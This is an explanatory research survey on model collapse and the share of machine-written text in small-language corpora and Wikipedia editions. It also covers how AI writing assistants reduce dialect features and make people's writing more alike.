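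The exact percentage of model-written text matters less than the size of the error that remains. Suppose that writers use a variant 10% of the time and that 1% of each generation's training text comes from the previous model, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The variant then settles at 9.96%. Adding more text in the same proportions would never bring it back to 10%, so this counts as collapse under a strict definition, but no reader would notice the difference.

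The loss can be worse for rare data. In *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues describe a learner that memorises answers to questions, a few common and most rare. Suppose model-written data cover only the 1,000 most common questions. A learner that sees nothing else never learns the rest, however much data it gets. If 2% of the data come from people, the error stays flat for a long time and then falls again, roughly as fast as the human data alone would allow, because the other 98% teach nothing about the rare questions. With the frequency pattern in the paper's simulations, the flat stretch lasts about 1.6 million examples.

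This full recovery is possible only when each question has one right answer, as in arithmetic. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that it cannot happen with ordinary text, where several continuations are acceptable, because a model trained on a mixture learns the mixture's proportions. Both *Grumbier* and *Kartoffel* are acceptable, for example. Extra text can teach a model that *Grumbier* exists, but the model will still use the word less than people do if it is rarer in part of the training text than in human writing.

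They also trained Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia over several generations. Mixing 2% human text into the generated text reduced the damage considerably. As in most of these experiments, they measured the damage as an average over all the text.

### Where a rare form settles

The mixing of human and model-written text fits into a short formula. Let *a* be the human share of each generation's training text, and let *g* be the sharpening effect of a temperature of 0.8, as described in the previous section. For a variant that people use 10% of the time,

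new share = *a* × 10% + (1 − *a*) × *g*(old share)

The table shows where the variant settles if people keep using it at the same rate.

| Human share of the training text | Variant's final share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.12% |

The loss does not continue indefinitely, because the human text keeps the variant's share from falling below *a* × 10%. Most of the decline comes early. When a tenth of the text is human, the share falls from 10% to 6.4%, 4.1%, 2.7% and 2.0% over the first four generations. Reducing the human text from all of the mix to half lowers the variant's long-run share by about a third, and reducing it further to a tenth lowers the remaining share by nearly four fifths.

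Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analyse the same kind of mixture for models that generate images by gradually removing noise. They show that fresh data make old errors fade. When a fraction *a* of the data is fresh, an error from *m* generations ago shrinks to (1 − *a*)^(2*m*) of its original size. After five generations, 0.1% of an error remains if half the data is fresh, and 35% remains if a tenth is fresh. If every generation adds a new error of the same size, the total approaches roughly 1.3 times a single error with half the data fresh and 5.3 times with a tenth fresh.

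They also ran 20 generations on artificial data. The output stayed stable with 90% fresh data. With 50% it spread out but kept its structure, and with 10% it drifted steadily apart. Here the output became more scattered rather than narrower.

An experiment on language models had more optimistic results. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) continued training models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures with up to 50% synthetic text. Scores on five tasks, including maths and reading comprehension, stayed within 3% of the baseline when the synthetic share was 20% or less, and fell by 8% to 15% when it was above 30%. The largest model tolerated about twice the synthetic share that the smallest did.

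This is weak evidence. The researchers report that the models' confidence became unreliable two to three generations before their accuracy fell, but they ran at most three generations. They also say the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues were about images, but the best-known one used a language model. None of the five tasks would reveal the loss of a dialect word. In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, typical bags became much rarer even though 56% of the training pictures in every round were real.

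Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, asked how much human text would guarantee that later models stay close to the first. In their setting, a model learns by counting which word follows each context, and each generation trains on the same human examples plus some that the previous model wrote. A later model's distance from the first then has an upper limit that does not grow with the number of generations. Keeping this limit small requires exponentially fewer synthetic examples than human ones.

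This condition is extremely strict. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and the distance must stay below 0.1, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. A million human examples of a context then allow about four synthetic ones, and a billion allow about 15. Staying within these limits guarantees closeness, but exceeding them doesn't necessarily cause a problem. Seddik and colleagues also prove that, with plenty of human examples, the overall variety of the output barely changes even if synthetic examples far outnumber human ones.

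Their guarantee covers only errors that arise by chance, because its models sample without temperature adjustment. It also measures distance from the first model, so it leaves out whatever that model had already lost compared with human text.

In a further simulation, each generation trained on ten examples drawn at random from the human text and all earlier models' output. Only one of 100 runs had collapsed to a single word after 500 generations. When each generation drew only on the most recent few models, collapse still occurred, but later than with the latest model alone. Keeping the old human text available therefore helps prevent collapse, even when each model trains on only a little of it.

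### The human share within each variety

A model learns how Egyptians write from Egyptian text and how Icelanders write from Icelandic text, so *a* in the formula should be the human share of the text in one variety. The human share of the whole web can be misleading, as the invented page counts below illustrate.

| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Human pages | 80,000,000 | 10,000 |
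| Model-written pages | 20,000,000 | 90,000 |
| Human share | 80% | 10% |
| Where a variant used 10% of the time settles | 9.1% | 1.5% |

The two languages combined have a human share of 79.9%, which looks safe. If each language has a variant of this kind, the combined figure is 9.05%, less than 0.01 percentage points below the figure for the large language alone. A developer who checked only the combined numbers would not see that the small language had lost most of its uses of the variant.

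In this example, extra human text helps most in the small language. Another 10,000 human pages would raise the variant's final share there from 1.5% to 2.8%, but the same number in the large language would have no measurable effect.

The same reasoning applies to a dialect within a language. If developers count Swiss German pages as German, they cannot work out the human share of Swiss German from the human share of German. They need a separate count for each variety, and therefore a language detector that can recognise each one.

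Small collections are also more affected by chance. Qiao and colleagues restate an earlier proof that when data accumulates without filtering, the output keeps a fixed fraction of its original spread. That fraction is about 98% when each generation adds 100 examples and 84% when it adds ten. These figures are for a bell curve, not text.

The formula doesn't account for multilingual models transferring some knowledge between languages, or for models learning from each other's output. Vu and colleagues find that a model can use other models' output to learn things missing from its own data, while the models' performance on shared tasks becomes more alike. If only one developer had a good dialect collection, other developers' models could learn some of the dialect from the output of that developer's model.

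The source of the synthetic text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that a model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if the data come only from stable sources. A model trained on human text and then left unchanged would be one such source. Its mistakes would remain but would not build up from one generation to the next.

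### Are small languages hit first?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse, however it is defined, threatens low-resource communities first and most severely. They reason that generated text can easily outnumber a small body of human text, and they expect the synthetic share to grow faster in small languages. Generating text is cheap, so its amount could scale with a community's population, while the amount of human text online depends on money and access. A poorer community would then have less text in total, and a larger share of it would be synthetic.

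Jarvis and colleagues also point out that, in the regression model by Dohmatob and colleagues, cutting prediction error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is human, and a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. Communities that can't pay for more human text would have to accept worse models or use synthetic text. They acknowledge that the regression model may be pessimistic.

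Languages such as Turkish and Swahili might be affected differently because they build long words out of many parts, so more of their word forms are rare. This is a hypothesis, and a tokenizer that splits words into their meaningful parts could weaken the effect.

All of this is inference from theory and from studies of other languages. Jarvis and colleagues add only one measurement, using GPT-2, a model from 2019. They measured how well GPT-2 predicted thousands of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French sentences were more predictable than Indonesian and Albanian ones. When they added a few thousand GPT-2-generated sentences, the distributions for all the languages moved towards more predictable text and began to overlap.

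They call this result preliminary, and it supports their position only weakly. They didn't retrain a model on the mixture, so the test cannot show that a model forgets anything. A model will usually find its own sentences more predictable than human ones, in any language. GPT-2 also learned mainly from English, so its difficulty with a language is a poor measure of how much text that language has. Swedish and Polish shifted most, and both have far more text online than most languages. The paper also gives the sample size as 5,000 generated sentences per language in one place and 2,000 in another.

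Jarvis and colleagues criticize most experiments on model collapse for using theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or languages with plenty of text. A proper test would train several generations of models on a low-resource language, vary the proportion of human-written text, and have native speakers check which words and constructions survive.

They also concede that models may stabilise after some generations and that the most extreme collapses occurred on rather small datasets. The effect of collapse is hard to separate from that of a resource gap that was already growing. If every language had the same synthetic share, large languages might reach the plateau first, because the plateau becomes more of an obstacle as developers add more data.

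Losing some irregularity could be useful. In experiments where people learn an invented language from the previous learner's output, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn, but it can also lose distinctions unless someone brings forgotten words back. Jarvis and colleagues think that models could take part in normal language change if there were a way to bring those words back, and that doing so would be hardest for the communities with the least text.

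Their most important concession is that users normally ask for a particular language or write in it, so the model does not choose languages according to their share of its training text. This makes a whole language less likely to drop out of model output than a simple calculation would suggest. Prompting protects forms within a language much less, because a user who asks for a story in Albanian rarely specifies which regional words it should contain.

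## How much text in small languages online was written by machines?

Rare forms fare worst in varieties where people wrote only a small share of the text, and for most small languages nobody knows that share. The best-known study of machine translation across the web uses pages from before ChatGPT. Wikipedia's language editions are easier to examine, and the share of machine-written text varies widely among them. By one estimate, bots wrote 99% of the articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, but many other small editions show few signs of mass production.

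### Sentences that exist in many languages at once

Software can translate a web page into twenty languages with little extra work, while a person usually translates it into only one, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to be a machine translation. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, using 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. Earlier researchers had extracted pairs of sentences that appeared to be translations of each other. Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs that shared a sentence, so that English *hello*, Spanish *hola* and Portuguese *olá* formed one group. This gave them 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

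The table shows how the groups differ. A program estimated the quality of the translations without comparing them to human ones, and professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Quality score | Length of English sentences (characters) | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
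| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

Thompson and colleagues concluded from the falling quality that machines had produced most of the translations in the larger groups.

Groups of matching sentences in three or more languages contain 57.1% of the sentences in the collection, but this is not the share of the web that is machine-translated. The collection leaves out every sentence without a match in another language, and only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a match. Most groups also include the original sentence. If all of them do, the groups in three or more languages hold 2.8 billion translations, or 44% of the collection.

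Text in small languages appears mostly in large groups of translations of the same sentence. The average group size was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages. They could compare translated sentences with the total for only the 54 largest languages, so the share for the other 36 is an extrapolation.

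The quality scores come from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, none of which is a small language. People also translate some texts, such as the Bible, into many languages, and religious sentences made up 3.4% of the pairs but 5.4% of the largest groups. Some of the fall in quality could come from bad matches, because merging pairs can group sentences that were never compared directly. The matching software also scored machine translations as closer to the original than human ones, so it probably collected too many of them.

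The basic conclusion still seems right. Quality fell in all eight translation directions, for both short and long sentences. The makers of another web collection used simple rules to detect common plug-ins that translate websites automatically. They told Thompson and colleagues that these rules removed most of their matched text in small languages that popular translation systems support.

The translated pages also come from a narrow range of registers. When Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 sentences from the conversation and opinion category, most came from low-effort articles, such as tips for new boat owners, that were probably written in English to earn advertising money. Even if the translations were flawless, a model trained on them would learn how English advice columns sound in the small language but little about how its speakers write to each other.

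### Why newer figures by language are missing

The 2026 web study by Visokay and colleagues gives a single figure for AI text across all non-English pages, 17.0%. Their main detector caught 36.3% of the machine-written texts in a multilingual test set, while a commercial detector caught 70.8%. They corrected for the misses with one rate for all non-English languages, because 55.5% of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages that none of their test sets covered.

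That correction could be badly wrong for a particular language. Suppose models wrote 40% of the pages in a small language, and the detector catches one in ten of them with no false alarms. It would flag 4% of the pages, and dividing by 36.3% would give an estimate of 11%, about a quarter of the true figure. The study also looks for text that language models wrote or revised, so it may miss a human-written article that an older program translated.

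Telling machine translation from human translation is harder still. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) gave three leading models from 2025 human-translated and machine-translated sentences without the originals. The table shows the percentage of human translations, then of machine translations, that each model labelled as machine-made.

| Sentences | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
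|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, standard test set | 23 / 27 | 27 / 25 | 25 / 14 |
| Swahili, conversational | 17 / 37 | 23 / 46 | 20 / 38 |
| Afrikaans, standard test set | 18 / 31 | 22 / 23 | 20 / 26 |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 19 / 33 | 21 / 25 | 20 / 24 |

On the standard Swahili sentences, GPT-5 labeled human translations as machine-made more often than it did machine translations. The models did better on Swahili conversation but still missed more than half of the machine translations.

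Classifiers trained to detect machine-translated text did well on the kind of text and the translation systems they had trained on, but missed far more when either changed. They did better on longer passages. Yemanberhan and colleagues also found that poor translations were the easiest to detect. An estimate based on such classifiers would therefore fall as translation software improved, even if the amount of machine-translated text stayed the same.

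Native speakers' judgments also leave the question open. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection of web text, speakers of 23 languages read random samples averaging 348 documents per language. They marked text as unnatural if it was, for example, a list of search terms, mostly boilerplate or a very obvious machine translation. The share marked unnatural varied widely between languages, and also between readers. Of two people who read Czech documents, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%.

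### Wikipedia's small editions

Wikipedia keeps the history of every article, so researchers can often see who or what created it. Wikipedia also matters more for small languages than for large ones, because Bible and Wikipedia sites supply most of the documents in many of FineWeb2's languages.

In September 2025 the journalist Jacob Judah reported on small Wikipedia editions in *MIT Technology Review*. Volunteers who worked on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Inuktitut edition, more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences appeared to contain machine-translated passages. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic edition, and when a new administrator took it over, he deleted almost everything.

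*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, reports a share for Swahili in the same range. It flagged an article if an editor created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if an account with a name ending in "bot" created it, or if such accounts made up most of its recent editors. These criteria flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and 7% or less in most European editions. The method counts translations that a person then carefully corrected and misses text translated elsewhere and pasted in, so the true share of raw machine translation could be higher or lower.

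The largest audit, *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024; final conference version July 2026), covers every edition except English. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues cleaned the articles the way developers clean web pages, removing text in the wrong script, then exact copies, then near-copies. Their software splits articles into short pieces and treats two articles as near-copies if more than 85% of their combined pieces appear in both.

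The near-copy step removed 28.33% of the articles but only 8.18% of the characters, because most of the removed articles were short. In Pangasinan, another language of the Philippines, the articles on three regions are identical except for the name, population, number of households and area. The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles and the Vietnamese edition 58% of its 1.3 million. The Swedish and Dutch editions lost 47% and 35%, though neither language is low-resource. In the Yorùbá edition, the search for exact copies had already removed almost 60% of the articles, many of which contained only a single word meaning "Reference".

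The 28.33% does not measure the share of text that was machine-translated. Editions with more bot-written articles lost more to the near-copy step (correlation 0.63), but most of these bots fill in templates, and the step would also remove repetitive pages written by people. It would keep a machine-translated English article if nothing else in the edition resembled it. Encouragingly, 113 of the languages with the least data had editions in the best of the four quality groups, but the groups reflect how much the filters removed, so a varied edition full of bad translations could rank well.

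Wikipedia editions in dialects have the same problem. The Egyptian Arabic edition has more than 1.6 million articles, but a program produced some of them by translating templates, so the total overstates how much people have written in the dialect. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) presents a tool that uses details such as an article's length and number of editors to tell these articles from human-written ones. Anyone who uses the edition as a sample of Egyptian writing needs to separate the two first.

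People can also damage an edition without any software, and even a perfect detector of machine writing would miss it. An American teenager who did not speak Scots began contributing to the Scots Wikipedia at the age of 12. DIGIT, a technology news site, put the total at about 27,000 articles and 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020. *The hijacking of the Scots language* (Wordsworth, 2020) puts the teenager's share at between a fifth and a half of the edition's 60,000 entries. One article calls the Catholic Church *the lairgest Christian denomination in aw the warld*, which is almost word-for-word English with the spelling changed. Members of the Scots community had been saying for years that something was wrong, according to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), but the problem became widely known only after a post on Reddit.

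### Does bad text lead to more bad text?

Judah's article describes a "doom spiral". People publish machine-written text in a small language, Common Crawl collects it, filters let it through, developers train on it, the models get worse at the language, and people use those models to publish more bad text. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

The first two steps are well established. The Wikipedia counts show that people publish such text, and studies by Thompson and colleagues and by Visokay and colleagues both found machine-written text in Common Crawl. But Wikipedia editors have restricted contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding invented content in the results, according to a report by the news site 404 Media quoted in Holwerda (2026), *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*.

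How much machine-written text survives filtering is only partly known. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found that a single content farm, an operation that mass-produces web pages, accounts for 5.32% of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, or about 1.4 million documents. The collection's own language and duplication checks did not catch them. Content farms may employ people, so this shows that mass-produced text gets through the filters, but not how much of it machines wrote. To measure how much machine translation survives, researchers would need to run pages of known origin through the same filters.

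Bot-written articles can also affect which pages the filters keep. FineWeb2 bases many of its quality rules on measurements of the typical page in each language's Wikipedia. In an edition like the Cebuano one, a typical page is a short template article, so the rules may keep similar pages and reject a person's long, irregular post.

Template pages are fairly easy to remove. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) reports that filtering cut nearly half of the articles from the Serbian Wikipedia but few from the Bulgarian and Slovenian ones. The remaining Serbian text was much more like a general collection of Serbian, with the difference in token frequencies falling from 0.72 to 0.27, where 0 means no difference. Machine translations of varied articles are harder to remove because they don't repeat one another.

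Developers have trained models on polluted Wikipedia editions. Tatariya and colleagues note that the unfiltered Cebuano, Swedish, Dutch and Vietnamese articles apparently went into multilingual BERT, an influential Google model from 2018. Less is known about current models because developers now disclose little about their data.

The same study has the closest test of whether such text makes models worse. Tatariya and colleagues trained pairs of small models in 50 languages, one on the full Wikipedia edition and one on the filtered version, and tested how well they sorted texts by topic. Most pairs scored within 0.05 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The filtered Cebuano model did 12% better than the unfiltered one. The filtered Acehnese model did about 12% worse, probably because its edition had only 13,000 articles and filtering removed more than half of them. Removing the same number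 of articles at random lowered scores much more than filtering did, which suggests that the filters mostly removed text of little value.

When they instead continued training an existing multilingual model, the filtered text usually helped in lower-quality editions, and Acehnese now gained 0.08. A model already trained on related languages can make better use of a small, clean collection. In another experiment with 100 languages in one model, filtering mostly made little difference to reading comprehension and slightly lowered scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

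Overall, low-quality Wikipedia text seems to do modest harm, and in a very small language, removing it can do more harm than keeping it. The experiments are limited evidence about the spiral for two reasons. The filters removed repeated and wrong-script text, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of bad translations. The tests also measured understanding rather than writing, and a model could sort Cebuano texts by topic well but still write Cebuano that no speaker would use.

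No one has measured the last step, from a worse model to more bad text. Researchers would have to show that a model deteriorated because of machine-written training text and that people then published its worse output. A simple calculation suggests that the error rate would level off, though perhaps at a high level. Suppose a translation model that learns only from human text makes errors in 10% of its sentences, and that each new model also copies every error in its training text. If 60% of that text comes from the previous model, the error rate rises from 10% to 16%, then 19.6%, and settles at 25%. It would keep rising only if the machine-written share also kept rising.

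Better methods could more than cancel this effect. If the model's own error rate fell from 10% to 5%, the same loop would settle at 12.5%. Translation software has improved greatly over the past decade. Thompson and colleagues note that much of the machine translation on the web is probably very poor by modern standards because it dates from earlier systems, so new pages could be better than the old ones they outnumber. But fewer errors would not necessarily mean more variety. The Transformer in the 2021 French experiment translated better than the older neural system but still never used *présidentes*.

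Speakers can also help build the software. Microsoft describes working with the Government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, to add the Inuktut languages, which include Inuktitut, to its translator. The community owns the resulting store of translations. The same tool lets people who speak no Inuktut publish pages in it. Thompson and colleagues do not expect large numbers of machine-translated pages in languages that translation software does not support, so a language may become exposed to them only when the software adds it.

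## Do writing assistants move people toward the standard variety?

Writing assistants make people's finished texts more alike and usually more formal. In one test, small models that polished texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English removed about half of the words and constructions that mark those varieties. There is much less evidence that people write differently after they stop using an assistant. The best evidence for a lasting effect concerns English words such as *delve*, which became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release and later declined.

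### An experiment in India and the United States

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest wrote without help. The suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, at most ten words at a time, and writers could press Tab to accept them.

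| Average per text | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken without suggestions | 278 | 232 |
| Seconds taken with suggestions | 180 | 161 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

Suggestions saved Indian participants 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians wrote fewer words per second for each suggestion they accepted. Time saved is a better guide, because their measure divides a person's whole writing speed, including the words they typed themselves, by the number of accepted suggestions. Anyone who accepts many suggestions therefore tends to score low.

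The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and wording. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the lists. The average similarity between an Indian's and an American's text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike, though by less.

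The researchers then compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards the Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, and part of the difference between them may be because suggestions made up more of the Indian texts. The tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the published significance levels imply.

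A classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing India would have been right for 36 of the 65 assisted emails, or 55%, so the classifier could barely distinguish the two groups. The email result is better evidence about language than the others because a request for leave rarely mentions a national dish or festival, but it rests on very few emails.

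The content changed too. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. None of the Indians writing alone chose sushi, but three of those with suggestions did. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 unassisted texts and 16 of 36 assisted ones. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestions changed people's choices. The descriptions differ more clearly. One Indian writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted text mentioned "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

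Better grammar does not explain the convergence. A grammar checker found a similar drop in errors in both countries, and the drop in the Indian texts was not statistically significant.

The experiment can't show lasting change, because each person took part once and nobody later wrote without suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues also did not count features of Indian English, so a text could keep *do the needful* (an Indian English phrase for "do what is necessary") and still look more American on their measures. Nor did they check whether the words people typed themselves had changed.

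### Whose words become more alike?

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared essays people wrote alone with essays they wrote with a model. Over 100 sessions, 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, wrote 300 essays. In each session, a person wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers knew whether a person or a model had written each character.

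InstructGPT and GPT-3 each supplied about a third of the text. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than essays people wrote alone, and repeated more five-word phrases. Essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied with either model as without one, so the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT inserted. It appeared only with InstructGPT, which had learned from human preferences.

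A writing assistant can make a dialect form rarer in written text without changing the writer's own habits. Suppose a writer uses a dialect form in 30% of the places where it could appear, and half of the finished text comes from suggestions that never contain it. The form then appears in only 15% of those places. If the writer stops using the assistant, the rate returns to 30%. A lasting effect on the writer would require the 30% itself to fall. Padmakumar and He studied only single interactions and note that repeated use might work differently.

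### Converging on a model's style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text each month in nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined more steeply in all three types of text.

The evidence for a link to AI is weaker. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT. In the news articles, the share of AI-written text did not predict later changes in variation. On Reddit it did, but with a delay of 20 months, and the data covered only two years after ChatGPT's release.

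In a more direct test, the same researchers had three models rewrite 2,000 texts written before ChatGPT. Variation usually fell, in one case by half, though one model made the abstracts more varied when asked to fix their grammar. Rewriting also weakened clues to the authors' identities. A classifier that guessed authors' age groups scored 0.35 out of 1 on the original texts and 0.26 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.24 for chance. The study covered traits such as age, gender and politics but not dialect.

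Newer models have the same tendency. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three changed 13 features of style in the same direction, whether told to "improve" the story or only to "rewrite" it. The rewrites had fewer contractions, fewer first-person pronouns and longer words. When told to preserve the author's voice, the models made changes that were about a third smaller but in the same direction.

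Each story's vocabulary became more varied, but the stories became more alike. They mostly lost a casual register, since the contractions they dropped belong to informal English almost everywhere.

Scientific papers show how widely a model's style can spread. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) identified 379 general words, such as *delves* and *potential*, whose use rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. The study extended earlier trends in word use and compared them with actual use, much as researchers estimate excess deaths in a pandemic.

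Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined this approach on 1.2 million papers. The earlier trend predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain *these*, but 50% did. Even if every abstract that a model had edited contained the word, the share of edited abstracts must be at least

(50% − 33%) / (100% − 33%) = 25%

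Using many words at once gives a higher minimum estimate, which reached 89% for complete papers in December 2025. This includes any detectable AI help, from a single polished paragraph to a whole draft. The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary followed its earlier trend, so a scientist who has picked up *delve* and now uses it unaided counts as an AI user.

Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the words that models favour much less often than papers from English-speaking countries did. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often. Both groups had moved towards this vocabulary, and an estimated 37% of 2025 papers from English-speaking countries showed signs of AI help, compared with 72% of those from other countries.

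### Losing dialect markers

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) counted dialect markers. They listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, collected texts containing them, and told five small open models to make the texts "more professional & grammatically correct".

| Kind of marker | Example | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and tone | *kindly do X*, *respected sir* | 71.5% |
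| Grammar | *discuss about* | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | *do the needful* | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

Their headline figure is much lower, at 10%, because it averages over texts. There were only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so more than half of the texts had none to lose, and the average evidently counts them as having kept everything. The 53.1% figure is more useful because it measures how often markers are lost.

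Instructing the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29%. If the loss of individual markers fell by the same proportion, the models would still remove about 38% of them.

The test has several weaknesses. The researchers did not ask speakers of the three varieties to judge the results. Many of the markers, such as *kindly*, also occur in other kinds of English, and some of the texts were emails from the American company Enron. The instruction invited formal editing, and a human editor might well have cut *kindly do the needful* too. Giving the same texts to human editors would show whether models remove more markers than people following ordinary office conventions.

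People can also mistake a model's style for a dialect. A popular theory held that ChatGPT overuses *delve* because workers in Nigeria and other African countries helped train it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) points out that, in a large collection of online news, the word is most common in Asian varieties such as Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, not in Nigerian or Ghanaian English. The mistake could harm African writers if readers take their ordinary prose for a chatbot's.

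### How the standard form gets into the text

An assistant that completes sentences influences people through its defaults, because accepting a suggestion takes one key and writing something else takes more effort. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people accepted 9% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a text and 16% in the last third. The defaults also depend on the model, so a company that builds a writing tool affects its users' dialect when it chooses one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that when models had to choose between a standard ending and an African American English (AAE) ending for an AAE opening, Microsoft's Phi-4 picked the standard ending 60% of the time, while Google's Gemma-3 picked the AAE ending 63% of the time.

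Corrections go further, because they tell the writer that a form is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had to turn off the spelling rules in LanguageTool, an open-source checker, because it treated Indian names as mistakes. Someone who repeatedly sees a dialect word marked as an error could plausibly stop writing it even where no checker is running, but these studies did not test that.

When a person asks for a rewrite, the model changes many things at once. It usually keeps the meaning, so the writer has little reason to compare the versions word by word and may not notice that *respected sir* has become *hello*.

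Some writers want the standard form. Models attach worse traits to people who write in African American English, and human readers can be prejudiced too, so a job applicant may have good reason to remove dialect from a letter. A writing assistant makes this easier, but the pressure to do it comes from whoever will read the letter.

Thejaswi and colleagues model this choice as a trade-off in which each writer gains clarity and apparent fluency by conforming but loses some personal style. Other people also benefit from a variety of styles, but a writer has no reason to consider that benefit. Their equations therefore predict that sensible individual choices can produce more uniformity than is best for the group. If dialect writers conform because readers would otherwise penalise them, persuading each writer not to conform would burden the people with the most to lose.

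User reports suggest that many don't welcome the changes. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, studied Black users of AI writing tools, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites their work as evidence that users find such corrections hurtful. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that African American users feel alienated both when a tool fails to recognise AAE and when it tries to imitate it. These reports describe users' reactions to the tools and don't measure whether their own writing changed.

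### Does the effect reach speech?

People can't paste a chatbot's sentence into an unplanned conversation, so a change in how they speak would be good evidence that they have absorbed a model's habits. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such a change in podcasts. Their data now run to April 2026 and contain 824,634 English-language episodes that software classified as unscripted.

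Researchers ranked words by how much more often OpenAI's models used them when editing human texts. They compared each favoured word with a mix of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, *delve* was about 44% more common than its comparison between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, but the change was clear for only 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates for ChatGPT, the increase disappeared.

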